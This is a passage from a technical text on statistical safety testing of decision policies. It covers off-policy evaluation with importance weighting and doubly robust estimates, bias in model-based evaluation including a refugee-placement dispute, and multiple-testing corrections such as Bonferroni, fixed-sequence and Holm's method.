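In the main experiment, a company wanted to text the users whom a message would be most likely to keep on its service. The new policy had to improve retention without raising messaging costs by more than 50%. There were 2,949 candidate policies, and the researchers drew samples of various sizes from about 13,000 records. With 12,000 records and bounds that hold for any sample size, the method returned a new policy in 99.3% of runs. The alternatives, three plain splits and a correction for testing all 2,949 policies, did so in at most 34%. The method's average gain in retention was 150% larger than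 the best alternative's, and it never returned an unsafe policy, judging by effects estimated from the company's data. With approximate bounds, which need less data, its advantage was smaller. At 1,000 records it returned a new policy about 50% more often than the best alternative, but at 4,000 the correction for testing all the policies gave a larger average gain than the method did.

The result depends on a low signal-to-noise ratio. On the artificial data with 2,500 policies, where differences between policies were easier to detect, the method returned a new policy in 20% of runs, compared with 51% for the plain split that used a quarter of the data for selection. *SNPL* attributes this to settings designed for noisy data.

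The method requires independent records, known treatment probabilities and a finite list of policies fixed beforehand. Building that list from data still requires a split. The company had about 1.2 million records, and the researchers used most of them to build the list, leaving only 13,000 for selecting and testing. A developer training a neural network would also need separate data to produce the candidate policies before using this method to choose among them.

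### When other corrections do better

Other methods correct the winner's estimated value without permanently setting data aside. In cross-fitting, the developer selects a winner on one half of the data and estimates its value on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. Resampling methods repeat the selection on many samples drawn from the original data, measure how much the winners' estimated values are inflated, and subtract that amount from the original estimate. Conditional inference adjusts the estimate and its confidence interval to account for choosing the option with the highest result.

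In May 2026, Berman and colleagues compared these methods in simulated experiments, mostly with two treatments and 20 to 100 people. No method was best for every purpose.

| Difference between the treatments | Least bias for the chosen treatment | Most reliable 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cross-fitting | Plain split |
| Small to moderate (0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations) | Cross-fitting | Conditional inference or empirical likelihood |
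| Large (0.8 standard deviations) | No correction | No correction |

Empirical likelihood builds an interval without assuming a distribution. The version here changes its critical value when the two treatments appear tied. Resampling often gave a low average squared error when differences were moderate, but its results depended heavily on settings such as the size of each new sample, and some versions overcorrected.

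For a safety test, a reliable interval matters more than an unbiased estimate. This counts against cross-fitting, whose intervals missed the true value too often in small samples when the treatments were tied. As with cross-validation, its estimate may also not describe any single policy, because the two halves of the data can select different ones. Conditional inference can produce infinitely long intervals when the leading policies perform similarly. The version in the comparison limits their length, but Berman and colleagues found it overly conservative. For yes-or-no outcomes, conditional inference and the usual interval from a plain split both missed the true value too often in small samples, while empirical likelihood kept its coverage close to 95%. A developer who splits the data and measures a yes-or-no harm can avoid this problem by using the exact binomial bound.

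The comparison also shows that splitting the data makes a developer more likely to choose the worse treatment. With 100 people and a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the treatments, a developer who uses all the data picks the worse one 16% of the time. With half the data, this rises to 24%. Resampling avoids this increase because it corrects the estimate while still using all the data to choose the treatment.

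These experiments compared a few fixed treatments, and most of the corrections are much harder to apply to a policy search. Berman and colleagues drew 200 resamples for each correction, and a developer who did the same for a neural network would have to train it 200 times. Conditional inference needs an exact description of the results that would have led to the same choice, which is easy to give when the choice is the higher of two averages but not when it is the outcome of a long training run. A plain split of the data requires neither the repeated training nor the exact description.

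## Testing a policy on logs of another policy's decisions

A developer often cannot test a new policy by running it, because that would expose people to the harm in question. The developer usually does have a log of the old policy's decisions. Each record shows the situation x, the action a that the old policy took, and whether harm followed. If the new policy would have acted differently, the log does not show whether harm would have followed. Off-policy evaluation is the task of using such a log to estimate how often harm would follow under the new policy.

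Suppose the old policy takes a risky action 20% of the time and a safe one otherwise, while the new policy takes the risky action 80% of the time. Harm follows 10% of risky actions and 1% of safe ones. In a typical log of 1,000 of the old policy's decisions, 200 risky actions lead to 20 harms and 800 safe actions lead to 8, so the harm rate is 2.8%. The new policy's harm rate would be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%. If the highest acceptable rate is 5%, a developer who relied on the harm rate in the log would approve an unsafe policy, even if the records were carefully held out.

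### Importance weighting

The log contains too few risky actions to represent the new policy and too many safe ones. Importance weighting corrects this by counting each record in proportion to how much more often the new policy would take the recorded action. Write p₀(a|x) for the probability that the old policy takes action a in situation x, and p(a|x) for the same probability under the new policy. The weight is

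w = p(a|x) / p₀(a|x).

A risky action gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a safe action gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The 20 harms after risky actions count as 80, and the 8 harms after safe actions count as 2. The total is 82 in 1,000 records, or 8.2%, which is the new policy's true harm rate.

To prove that the estimate is unbiased, let y be 1 if harm followed and 0 otherwise, and let q(x, a) be the chance of harm after action a in situation x. The old policy chose the actions in the log, so the average weighted outcome in situation x is

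E[w·y | x] = Σ p₀(a|x) · [p(a|x) / p₀(a|x)] · q(x, a) = Σ p(a|x) · q(x, a),

where the sums run over the possible actions. The old policy's probabilities cancel, and what remains is the new policy's chance of harm in that situation. Averaging over situations gives its harm rate. The estimate that Li and Imai use for randomised trials works in the same way: a fixed treatment rule gives a weight of zero to everyone whose treatment differed from what the rule recommends.

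The proof treats p as fixed, so the developer must choose the new policy without using these records. Otherwise a search could find a policy that gives the other action to every person who came to harm in the log. Each of those records would then have a weight of zero, so the measured harm would be zero.

Weighting makes the estimate noisier. In the example, a record scores 4 with probability 0.02, 0.25 with probability 0.008, and zero otherwise. The variance of one score is

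0.02 × 4² + 0.008 × 0.25² − 0.082² = 0.314,

compared with 0.082 × 0.918 = 0.075 for a case in which the new policy actually runs. The variance is about four times as large, so 1,000 logged records are worth about 240 cases under the new policy. The cost depends on the direction of the change. If the old policy were the bold one and the new policy the cautious one, the variance would be only a third larger than that of running the new policy, because the log would contain plenty of the harmful outcomes.

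The scores are no longer zero or one, so the exact binomial bound does not apply. Hoeffding's inequality still applies, but the scores now range from 0 to 4, so its margin is four times as wide, at 15.5 percentage points for 1,000 records and δ = 0.05. The t bound has a margin of 2.9 points, but with scores this skewed, an upper t bound tends to be too low, which could let an unsafe policy pass.

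A common variant divides the weighted harms by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. This self-normalised estimate usually has lower variance, but it is slightly biased. The 2015 algorithm by Thomas and colleagues uses the self-normalised estimate to predict performance during the search and the unbiased one for the safety test.

### Sequences of decisions

An insulin controller chooses a dose at every meal, and each dose affects the blood sugar it will face at the next. For such a policy the developer has to weight the whole sequence of T decisions, and the weights multiply:

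w = [p(a₁|x₁) / p₀(a₁|x₁)] × … × [p(a_T|x_T) / p₀(a_T|x_T)].

The probability of a sequence also depends on how the patient's body responds to each dose. That part is the same under both policies, so it cancels and the developer does not need to know it. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) uses the same cancellation for a robot that works with other robots. The weights contain only the tested robot's action probabilities, provided that its teammates respond to a given situation in the same way whichever policy it follows.

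The product quickly becomes very large or very small. If the choice between the risky and safe actions in the example comes up ten times in a row, a typical sequence from the old policy has two risky decisions and a weight of 4² × 0.25⁸, or 1/4,096. A typical sequence from the new policy has eight risky decisions and a weight of 4,096. The new policy would take eight or more risky actions in 68% of sequences, but the old policy does so in only about 1 in 13,000, so a log of 1,000 sequences from the old policy has a 93% chance of containing none.

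If serious harm happens only after eight or more risky actions, the estimated harm rate is therefore zero in 93% of logs. In the remaining logs, a single harmful record puts the estimate at 410% or more. The estimate is correct on average over all logs, but almost every developer would see one that is far too low. When the estimate is zero, the t and bootstrap bounds would be zero too, for the reason given earlier for harms absent from the sample.

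Policies that stay close to the old one are much easier to test. If the old policy takes an action half the time and the new one takes it 60% of the time, the mean squared weight, which is 1 for identical policies, is 1.04 for one decision, 1.5 for ten and about 50 for a hundred. Even a small change is therefore hard to test over a long sequence.

### What the log must contain

The weights are correct only if the developer knows the old policy's probabilities. Suppose the old policy took the risky action 10% of the time but the developer believes it was 20%. The developer would then use weights of 4 and 0.25 and estimate a harm rate of 4.2%, about half the true figure, so the new policy would seem to meet the 5% limit. Software that makes random choices can store the probability with each decision. When people made the decisions, the developer must estimate the probabilities from the records,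 which works only if they contain everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. If doctors gave a risky drug to patients who looked robust, and nobody recorded how robust they looked, the drug will appear safer than it is.

The old policy must also have tried every action that the new policy might take, in every situation where it might take it. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, call this full support and show exactly what happens without it. The average estimate is too low by

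E[Σ p(a|x) · q(x, a)],

where the sum runs over the actions that the old policy never took in situation x. These actions contribute nothing because no record contains them. If the old policy in the example had always acted safely, the safe records would have a weight of 0.2 and the estimated harm rate would be 0.2%. The missing 8 percentage points are the harm from risky actions, and a larger log would not reveal them.

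Thomas and colleagues note in their 2015 paper that missing actions lead to an underestimate. This was cautious in their setting because they were estimating rewards and wanted evidence that the new policy's reward was high enough. When the estimate is of harm rather than reward, the same error makes an untried action look harmless. A developer can reverse the error by estimating how often the new policy causes no harm and subtracting the result from 1. In the example, the estimated harmless share is 0.2 × 99% = 19.8%, which gives a harm rate of 80.2%. This method treats every untried action as certain to cause harm, so the policy would fail until someone had tried the risky action.

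The average weight shows whether the logs are missing actions that the new policy takes. With full support, the average is 1, apart from sampling noise. Otherwise, it falls below 1 by the share of the new policy's actions that the old policy never tried, so in the example it would be 0.2. The self-normalised estimate hides this shortfall because it divides by the sum of the weights. In the example, it would give a harm rate of 1%.

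A search that uses weighted estimates can favor policies that take actions the old policy never tried. Sachdeva and colleagues describe a case that can be restated in harm rates. A good policy harms 10% of people and a bad one harms 70%, but 60% of the bad policy's actions are ones the old policy never took. If all of those actions cause harm, the logs contain none of that harm, so the bad policy's estimated harm rate is also 10%. The search may then choose the bad policy, even with unlimited data.

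They compare three remedies. The developer can forbid untried actions, but this may rule out the best ones, and the system must then check the old policy before each decision. The developer can instead use a model to predict the missing outcomes, but the estimate is then only as good as the model. Finally, the developer can limit the search to policies that rarely take untried actions, which worked particularly well in their experiments and took little computation.

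Weighting also assumes that a policy's value is an average of individual outcomes. Guo, Jordan and Zhou (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Policy-Dependent Optimization Response*, study cases where it is not. For example, a ride-hailing company might offer bonuses to some drivers, which changes the cost of each possible trip, and then match all drivers and riders at the lowest total cost. Even if the individual cost estimates are unbiased, the estimated cost of the best matching is too low on average, because the matching favours trips whose costs were underestimated. Guo and colleagues correct for this by adding small random changes to the problem and measuring how the solution changes.

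### Predicting the missing outcomes

Instead of reweighting the outcomes in the log, a developer can fit a model q̂(x, a) that predicts the chance of harm after each action. The model-based estimate is the average prediction for the actions that the new policy would take:

(1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ p(a|xᵢ) · q̂(xᵢ, a).

This estimate has low variance because it contains no large weights, and can be computed even for actions that are rare in the log. Its errors come from the model. If the model predicts a harm rate of 5% for risky actions instead of 10%, the estimated harm rate in the example is 4.2% instead of 8.2%.

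A doubly robust estimate starts from the model and uses weighting to correct it. To the model-based estimate it adds

(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ · (yᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)),

the weighted average of the model's errors on the recorded actions. In the example, the model is wrong by 5 percentage points on risky actions, which make up 20% of the log and have a weight of 4. The correction is 0.2 × 4 × 5 = 4 points, and the sum is the true 8.2%. With known action probabilities and full support, the correction equals the model's bias on average, whatever the model is, so even a bad model leaves the estimate unbiased. If the probabilities are wrong but the model is right, the estimate still approaches the true value as the log grows, which is why it is called doubly robust.

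| Estimate | What makes it correct | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Correct action probabilities and full support | High variance when the new policy favours actions that are rare in the log |
| Model-based | A model without bias on the new policy's actions | Bias that the log may not reveal |
| Doubly robust | Correct action probabilities and full support, or a correct model | Still noisy when the weights are large |

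A good model reduces the variance by predicting part of the outcome, but the reduction can be small for rare yes-or-no harms. Even if the model used the exact values of both harm rates in the example, the variance would fall by only 8%, because most of the noise comes from whether a particular risky action causes harm. A model that could predict from x which people were in danger would help more.

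The developer also has to fit the model and compute the correction on separate records. A flexible model fits its own training records too closely, so its errors there are too small to reveal its bias. For this reason, Zorzi and colleagues used one part of their data to learn how the environment and the other robots behave, and the rest to test the policies. The confidence bound they used also requires scores of zero or more, but in the example, a risky action that caused no harm scores 0.042 − 4 × 0.05 = −0.158. They therefore added a constant large enough to make every score at least zero, then subtracted it from the final bound.

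### Why a split does not rescue a biased model

A developer who distrusts the model used in the search might fit a second model on separate data and use that one for the evaluation. This removes the classical winner's curse, in which a search exploits random errors, but Bastani and colleagues prove in their 2026 paper that a large bias can remain. They allow for four separate samples, to fit a model for the search, carry out the search, fit a second model, and evaluate the policy with it. The bias of the model-based estimate is then

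E[Σ p(a|x) · (q̂(x, a) − q(x, a))],

the second model's average error on the actions that the policy takes. If the errors were pure noise, they would average to zero. But two models of the same kind tend to make the same mistakes, and the search has already steered the policy towards actions for which the first model was too optimistic.

In their first example, a single treatment can be given at any dose from 0 to 1. The benefit rises in proportion to the dose up to a turning point, then falls to zero at the full dose. The developer fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited data from a randomised experiment. If the turning point is at a dose of 0.99, the line's typical error is only 6% of the maximum benefit, because the line is badly wrong only for doses above 0.99. But the line keeps rising, so the search picks the full dose, where the predicted benefit is 99.5% of the maximum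 and the true benefit is zero. Fitting a second model to another unlimited sample would produce the same line and so confirm the prediction.

A model can mislead the search even when it is able to describe the truth, unlike the straight line, which cannot describe a benefit that rises and falls. In the other example, there are two cities, A and B, and a refugee's outcome depends on a personal trait but not on the city. The agency has sent almost everyone to B, so the data hardly show whether the trait matters in both cities or only in B. Flexible models need regularisation, a penalty that keeps them from fitting noise, and a common form of it splits the effect equally between these two explanations. The fitted model then predicts that the trait matters only half as much in A as in B. The search therefore sends people with an unfavourable trait to A, where the model predicts that it will hurt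 them less. If the outcome is b times the trait, and the trait has a standard normal distribution, the model predicts an average gain of about 0.2b, although placement makes no difference.

A second sample would lead to the same equal division and the same false gain. The model would also pass the usual checks, because it predicts accurately for the many people in B and hardly changes from one sample to the next. The error would disappear with enough people in A, but the developer cannot tell from the overall accuracy whether there are enough.

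Model-based evaluation is common in at least one field. Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of *Management Science* and found 875 articles. They used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, then read the 111 articles that remained. Of these, 55 fitted a model to data, used it to optimise a decision, and reported an improvement. All but two relied on a model to measure the improvement, and 35 used the same model that had produced the decision. Twenty-five articles defended their estimates by citing the model's accuracy, and 19 by citing its stability. Only four used separate data to fit a model for evaluation, and none had data from a randomised trial. The survey shows how often researchers take this risk, but not how many of the reported improvements were false.

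### The refugee-matching dispute

Bastani and colleagues modelled their refugee simulation on the real placement of refugees in American cities. Resettlement agencies want as many refugees as possible to find work within about 90 days. In 2018, Kirk Bansak and colleagues proposed an algorithm that predicts each refugee's chance of employment in each city and then finds the best overall placement within the cities' capacities.

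In the simulation, each person's chance of employment was the average of two numbers, one that depended on the person and one that depended on the city. If two refugees swapped cities, one would gain exactly what the other lost. With every city filled to capacity, every placement therefore had the same expected employment rate. Each run had 43 cities and used 33,000 refugees to train a model and 1,000 to test the placement.

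The model-based estimates nevertheless showed gains with all three kinds of model tested. The gain was around 60% with boosted decision trees, the kind used in the 2018 study, and more moderate with the other two. Bastani and colleagues warn against concluding that the other two are safer, because the ranking changed in other versions of the simulation. They also refitted each model on resampled training data, a check that another group had used to support its results. Refitting left one model's bias as large as before, reduced the boosted trees' bias but left it large, and removed most of the third model's bias. The simulation did not include a second model fitted on fully separate data, so only the two mathematical examples support the claim that splitting the data fails.

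Importance weighting gave the right answer on average, but its estimates varied too much to be useful. If all 43 cities were the same size, only about 23 of the 1,000 test refugees would have gone to the city the new policy recommends for them, and the estimate would depend only on those 23. The developer is left with a precise estimate that may be badly biased, because the unbiased estimate is too noisy to reveal the bias. Bastani and colleagues consider this the most dangerous situation, and think it is common when there are enough data to fit a convincing model but too few to test the policy.

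They acknowledge that a false gain in a simulation does not show that the real gains were false. They sent their criticism to the researchers before publishing it, and Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* with estimates that use the recorded outcomes. The table shows the results for the placements from the 2018 study, where 33.7% of the refugees actually found work. Gains are in percentage points.

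| Estimate | Gain in employment | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 13.2 | None reported |
| Importance weighting (self-normalised) | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| Doubly robust | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 |
| Doubly robust, with match rates measured for each city | 10.8 | 1.1 to 20.6 |

The weighted estimate is slightly higher than the model-based one, so there is no sign of the inflation seen in the simulation. Bansak and colleagues repeated the comparison in ten set-ups, varying the data, the models, the assignment method and the treatment of small cities, and the weighted estimate was higher in six. They suggest that their models underestimated the differences between cities, because regularisation pulls predictions towards the average, and that good placements were therefore worth more than predicted. Regularisation had the opposite effect in Bastani and colleagues' example. The direction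 of the effect depends on the data, which is a reason to check any model against recorded outcomes.

The size of the gain remains uncertain. Across the ten set-ups, the weighted estimate ranged from 1.6 to 20.7 points, and its interval excluded zero in six. The set-ups reuse two overlapping sets of records, so their results are not independent. The intervals were also calculated as if each person were placed independently, but agencies place families together, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

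The choice of estimate would decide whether the new placements pass a safety test. Suppose the test requires that they not lower employment, with δ = 0.05. For the 2018 placements, the one-sided normal lower bound on the gain is 2.0 points with weighting, which passes, and −2.3 points with the standard doubly robust estimate, which fails. The developer therefore has to choose the estimate, like the confidence bound, before seeing the results.

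### Choosing between policies with weighted estimates

Importance weighting can also mislead a developer who uses it to choose between policies, even though each estimate is unbiased. Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, call a selection method unfair if it picks the worse of two policies more often than the better one. (This has nothing to do with fairness between groups of people.)

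Their main example is a chain of ten positions. At each step, a policy can go left, which returns it to the start and gives a reward of 1, or go right, which moves it one position along and gives no reward. At the end of the chain, going right gives a reward of 10 every time. The logged policy chooses left or right with equal probability at each of 200 steps. One candidate policy goes left 99% of the time and the other goes right 99% of the time. The second collects almost nine times as much reward, yet with 1,000 logged sequences, importance weighting ranks the first higher about 60% of the time. The self-normalised version does so about 95% of the time.

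Both candidates differ from the old policy by the same amount, so their weights have the same distribution. But the better policy earns its reward through long runs to the right, which are rare in the log. Its estimate is usually far too low, but occasional enormous values make the average correct. The worse policy earns small rewards that appear throughout the log. The safety risk is the same as in the sequence of ten risky decisions, because a policy that causes harm only after a long series of unusual actions will usually look safer than one that causes small, frequent harms.

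Weighting also favours policies that lead to short sequences, because their weights are products of fewer factors and so stay larger. In another of their examples, half of the sequences last 2 steps and half last 80. The better policy earns about 40 per sequence, but its median weighted estimate was 0.01. The worse policy earns about 1.4, and its median estimate was 0.98. This could matter for a tutoring program or a chatbot, where a bad policy may drive users away early.

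Doroudi and colleagues prove that the choice between two policies is fair if

w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ ≤ d · √(2n / ln 2),

where w₁ and w₂ are the largest possible weights, V₁ and V₂ are the largest possible rewards, d is the true difference between the policies and n is the number of sequences. In practice, both policies have to stay close to the old one, or differ greatly in value. The developer does not know d and has to assume a value for it. An alternative needs no such assumption: it returns a policy only if a confidence bound on the difference excludes zero, and otherwise makes no choice. These guarantees rely on Hoeffding's inequality and would often lead to no choice at all, so the researchers also propose a practical remedy for sequences of different lengths. It computes a separate estimate for each length and then combines them. This corrected most of the wrong choices in their examples, but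 it comes with no guarantee.

An unfair choice on the selection data leads to worse candidates. The test on held-out data needs a bound that allows for rare, very large weights.

### Fitting the outcome model without a split

The doubly robust estimate normally requires separate data to fit the outcome model, which leaves fewer records for both fitting and evaluation. The developer can avoid most of this loss with cross-fitting, described earlier as a correction for a winner's estimate, by scoring each part of the held-out data with an outcome model fitted on the other parts. This use of cross-fitting does evaluate a single policy, because only the outcome model changes from part to part.

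*High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation Without Sample Splitting Using an Onsager Correction* (Jain, Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) goes further and uses every record both to fit the model and to correct it. It studies neural networks in problems where the number of facts about each person grows in proportion to the number of records. In such problems, a model fitted on part of the data can remain noticeably worse than one fitted on all of it, however large the log. But the paper also proves that if the records are reused without a further correction, the doubly robust estimate can converge to a wrong value after a single step of training, because training has already moved the model towards each record's own outcome.

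Their method calculates how much each record influenced its own prediction during training and removes that influence. The corrected estimate then approaches the true value as the data grow, even if the model never becomes accurate. The proof assumes normally distributed facts about each person, a particular form for the outcomes, and an old policy that chose each action with a known probability, the same for everyone. A randomised trial could meet the last condition, but most logs from a working system would not.

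Jain and colleagues also require the new policy to be fixed independently of the log. Their correction allows the outcome model to share data with the test, but the developer still needs separate data to choose the policy.

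## Testing several policies on the same held-out data

The search on D1 often leaves several promising candidates, and a developer who can test only one may pick one that fails. The developer can instead test many policies on the same held-out data, D2, and keep the chance of releasing an unsafe one at or below δ by making the tests stricter than level δ. The tests must be stricter because each extra test gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass by luck. The developer must also fix the list of policies before looking at D2, since policies designed after seeing results there need other corrections.

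### Dividing the error level

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, is to test each of K policies at level δ/K. An unsafe policy then passes its test with probability at most δ/K. At most K of the policies are unsafe, so the probability that any unsafe policy passes is at most K × δ/K = δ. This bound holds however strongly the results are correlated, so the developer can test every policy on the same cases.

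The K confidence bounds all hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. When they do, every policy that passes is safe. The developer can therefore choose among the passing policies for any reason, including their results on D2.

The price is a wider margin. Hoeffding's inequality gives

√(ln(K/δ) / 2n)

for a harm rate measured on n cases. The table shows this margin for 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, together with the exact binomial test for a limit of 7%.

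| Policies tested | Hoeffding margin (points) | Cases needed to keep a 3.9-point margin | Most harms that pass the exact test | Chance that a policy with a 5% harm rate passes | Chance that a policy with a 4% harm rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 1,000 | 56 | 83% | 99% |
| 20 | 5.5 | 2,000 | 47 | 37% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 7.8 | 4,100 | 36 | 2% | 29% |

The margin grows slowly because large sampling errors are exponentially rarer than small ones. Going from 20 policies to 10,000 makes each test 500 times stricter but widens the margin by less than 50%.

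Testing one policy can still be better than testing all twenty. Suppose only one of the twenty is safe, with a harm rate of 4%, and the others are far enough over the limit that they almost never pass. Testing all twenty gives the developer an 88% chance of a safe policy. Testing only the favourite from D1 does better if the developer picks the safe policy more than 89% of the time. If the safe policy's harm rate is 5%, the developer needs to pick it only more than 44% of the time, because the stricter test used for all twenty often rejects such a policy.

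A compromise is to divide δ unequally. The developer could give half of it to the favourite and split the other half among the remaining nineteen, as long as D1 alone determines the shares. The favourite then passes with up to 54 harms and the others with up to 46. A favourite with a 5% harm rate passes 75% of the time, compared with 37% under equal shares, while the limit for each of the others is only one harm lower.

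### Testing in a fixed order

A developer can also use the full δ for every test and stop at the first failure. The developer uses D1 to put the policies in order, tests them one at a time on D2, and may return any policy that passed. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) includes this fixed-sequence method in a general framework for choosing a system's settings while controlling its error rate.

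Given D1 and the resulting order, let j be the first unsafe policy in that order. The developer tests any other unsafe policy only if j has passed, so any error requires j to pass. This happens with probability at most δ, so the probability of any error is also at most δ. The developer does not need to know which policy j is.

A bad order can keep safer policies from being tested. If the first policy harms 8% of people, it passes the exact test only about 0.2% of the time. When it fails, the developer stops and returns No Solution Found, even if the other nineteen policies each have a harm rate of 4%. If δ were split equally among the twenty policies, each of those nineteen would have an 88% chance of passing.

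The method works best when the policies have a natural order, as when they differ only in the threshold of a filter that blocks risky responses. The developer tests the strictest threshold first, then loosens it step by step. If harm rises as the threshold loosens, stopping when a policy fails the test loses little, because the remaining policies are even more harmful. If the developer is unsure of the order, they can start at several points in the list and give each starting point an equal share of δ.

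### Holm's method and closed testing

Holm's method, from 1979, orders the policies by their test results. A policy's p-value is the smallest error level at which it would pass its test. The developer sorts the policies from the lowest p-value to the highest and compares the first p-value with δ/K, the second with δ/(K − 1), and so on, stopping at the first policy whose p-value is above its threshold.

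The tests become easier to pass as policies pass, but the probability of passing any unsafe policy remains at most δ. If m of the policies are unsafe, all m are still on the list just before the first of them passes, so that policy's p-value must be at most δ/m. Each unsafe policy has a p-value that low with probability at most δ/m, so the probability that any of the m does is at most δ.

Holm's method is a shortcut for a more general procedure, closed testing. For every group of policies on the list, the developer tests, at level δ, the claim that all the policies in the group are unsafe. A policy passes only if the developer rejects this claim for every group that contains it. One group consists of exactly the unsafe policies. An unsafe policy can pass only if the developer wrongly rejects the claim about that group, which happens with probability at most δ. With 24 policies there are about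 16.8 million groups, but if the developer uses a Bonferroni test for each group, Holm's method gives the same answer with at most 24 comparisons.

*StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) applies this to 24 versions of a language-model system, which combine six models with two system prompts and two levels of randomness. Three other models grade each response, and a formula turns their grades into a score from 0 to 100. The goal is a high floor, a score that no more than 10% of responses fall below. The method proposes a floor for each version using 4,000 prompts, then checks it with an exact binomial test on 2,500 fresh prompts. The safety property g is thus the share of responses below the proposed floor, minus 10%.

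In a worked example, the policy with the tenth-lowest p-value had 209 of its 2,500 responses below its floor, giving a p-value of 0.0029. This is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/24 = 0.0021 but below Holm's threshold for the tenth-lowest p-value, 0.05/15 = 0.0033, so the policy passed only under Holm's method. It also had the highest floor of those that passed, so Holm's method changed which policy the developer would deploy.

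Over 500 trials, Holm's method certified an average of 10.8 versions per trial, compared with 7.4 for Bonferroni on the same proposals. It raised the average floor of the chosen version from 60.9 to 62.4 and cut refusals from 5.6% to 2.4%. The chosen version's floor was valid in 96.4% of trials, in line with the 95% guarantee. That guarantee covers the graders' scores, not actual harm to people.

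Holm's method never passes fewer policies than Bonferroni, because none of its thresholds is below δ/K. It can pass more only if at least one policy passes at δ/K, so the two methods give the same result when only one policy on the list is good enough to pass.

### Policies with correlated errors

Dividing δ equally makes each test stricter than necessary when the policies are nearly the same. If all twenty were identical, they would pass or fail together, and a single test at level δ would cover them all. With normally distributed estimates, a bound for one policy needs a margin of 1.64 standard errors, and the Bonferroni correction for twenty raises this to 2.81. If every pair of estimates has a correlation of 0.9, a margin of about 2.2 is enough.

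Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024), in *CSPI-MT*, use this correlation to test rules that treat everyone whose score is above a cutoff. Two neighbouring cutoffs treat almost the same people, so their estimates have similar errors. The procedure has four steps:

1. On a fifth of the data, find the cutoff with the best predicted chance of passing. Add cutoffs with larger estimated benefits, as long as the predicted lower bounds for all the selected cutoffs stay above zero.
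2. On the other four fifths, estimate each selected cutoff's improvement over the existing policy, and the correlations between these estimates.
3. Simulate 10,000 sets of errors with the same correlations and record the largest overestimate in each set, measured in standard errors. The value that only a share δ of the sets exceed becomes the margin for every cutoff.
4. Among the cutoffs that pass, return the one with the highest estimated benefit on all the data.

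At δ = 0.05, this method passed a new policy more often than a t-test version of the 2015 algorithm by Thomas and colleagues: more than twice as often in two simulations, and about 50% more often on data from a French experiment with 33,797 job seekers. A version of the 2015 algorithm with a finite-sample guarantee never found an improvement, although at least half of the cutoffs were better than the existing policy.

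Testing several cutoffs cannot explain all of this gain, because a version that tested only one cutoff also more than doubled the pass rate in the simulations. Both versions use a doubly robust estimate, which is usually more precise than the importance weighting in the 2015 algorithm. Their tests are also calibrated, meaning the actual error rate comes close to δ in the hardest cases instead of staying far below it. But the guarantee is only approximate, because it relies on the estimates being close to normally distributed.

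### Several patient groups

Even when a policy is safe for patients as a whole, its safety for a small group of them may be unknown. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (Li and Yu, 2026) tests medical-imaging policies for both kinds of safety. Each policy takes the output of a trained classifier and returns a set of possible diagnoses and an action, such as routine follow-up or urgent referral. The harm rate is the share of severe cases that receive a harmful action, such as routine follow-up for melanoma. The true diagnosis must also be in the returned set at least 95% of the time.

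Li and Yu divide the available cases into three parts. They build a list of M policies on the first part, check the diagnosis requirement on the second, and test for harm on the third. With G harm tests per policy, one for all severe cases and one for each smaller group, they run every test at level

δ / (M(1 + G)),

where the extra 1 is for the diagnosis requirement. All the tests use exact binomial bounds. If any policies pass both the diagnosis test and the harm test for all severe cases, the method returns the one with the lowest average loss, based on costs that clinicians assigned to each action. Each smaller group then gets a separate verdict.

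Testing one candidate for several properties needs no correction for multiple testing if the candidate must pass every test. Here, a policy can pass without passing the test for every group, and a separate safety claim is made for each group whose test it passes. Each additional group adds a chance of making a false claim, so the correction must account for the number of groups tested.

The table shows how many severe cases the main harm test would need with δ = 0.05, even if a policy made no errors.

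| Application | Policies tested | Severe cases available | Needed for a 1% limit | Needed for a 2% limit | Needed for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 chest X-rays | 2,394 | 366 | 1,233 | 614 | 242 |
| Skin lesions | 336 | 344 | 1,015 | 505 | 199 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 126 | 65 | 918 | 457 | 180 |

No policy could pass at 1% or 2%. At 5%, policies passed for chest X-rays and skin lesions. When no policy passes, which counts as a refusal for a safety decision, the method still reports one that meets weaker criteria, labeling the evidence as only descriptive.

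The chosen chest X-ray policy gave a harmful action in 2 of the 366 severe cases, or 0.5%, but the upper bound on its true harm rate was 4.69%. Much of this gap comes from testing 2,394 policies. With the same two errors, a single test at δ = 0.05 would have given a bound of about 1.7%.

Li and Yu also used the first part of the data to shorten the chest X-ray list. Testing only the top policy reduced the number of error-free cases needed for a 1% limit from 1,233 to 459, which was still more than the 366 available. That policy made 4 errors, compared with 2 for a policy on the full list, but its bound was lower, at 3.14%, because its test needed a much smaller correction.

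For skin lesions, the policy that passed the 5% limit for all severe cases also passed for melanoma. Li and Yu did not accept that it met the limit for squamous-cell carcinoma, a rarer cancer, because there were only 42 cases. Even with no errors among them, the upper bound was 21.6%. Testing just one policy on this group alone would still have given a bound of 6.9%, so the developer needs more patients from this group.

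### Why the chosen policy looks too useful

If the developer chooses the passing policy that looks most useful, they will tend to overestimate its usefulness, which is another winner's curse. For example, ten policies might pass that each truly help 50% of patients. If the developer measures each on 1,000 independent cases, the one that looks best will appear to help about 52.4% on average.

The safety bound remains valid because the developer made it wide enough to cover all the policies at once, including whichever one would later look most useful. The usefulness estimate has no such margin, and Li and Yu state that their method gives no guarantee about it. They report the chosen policy's performance on separate test data.

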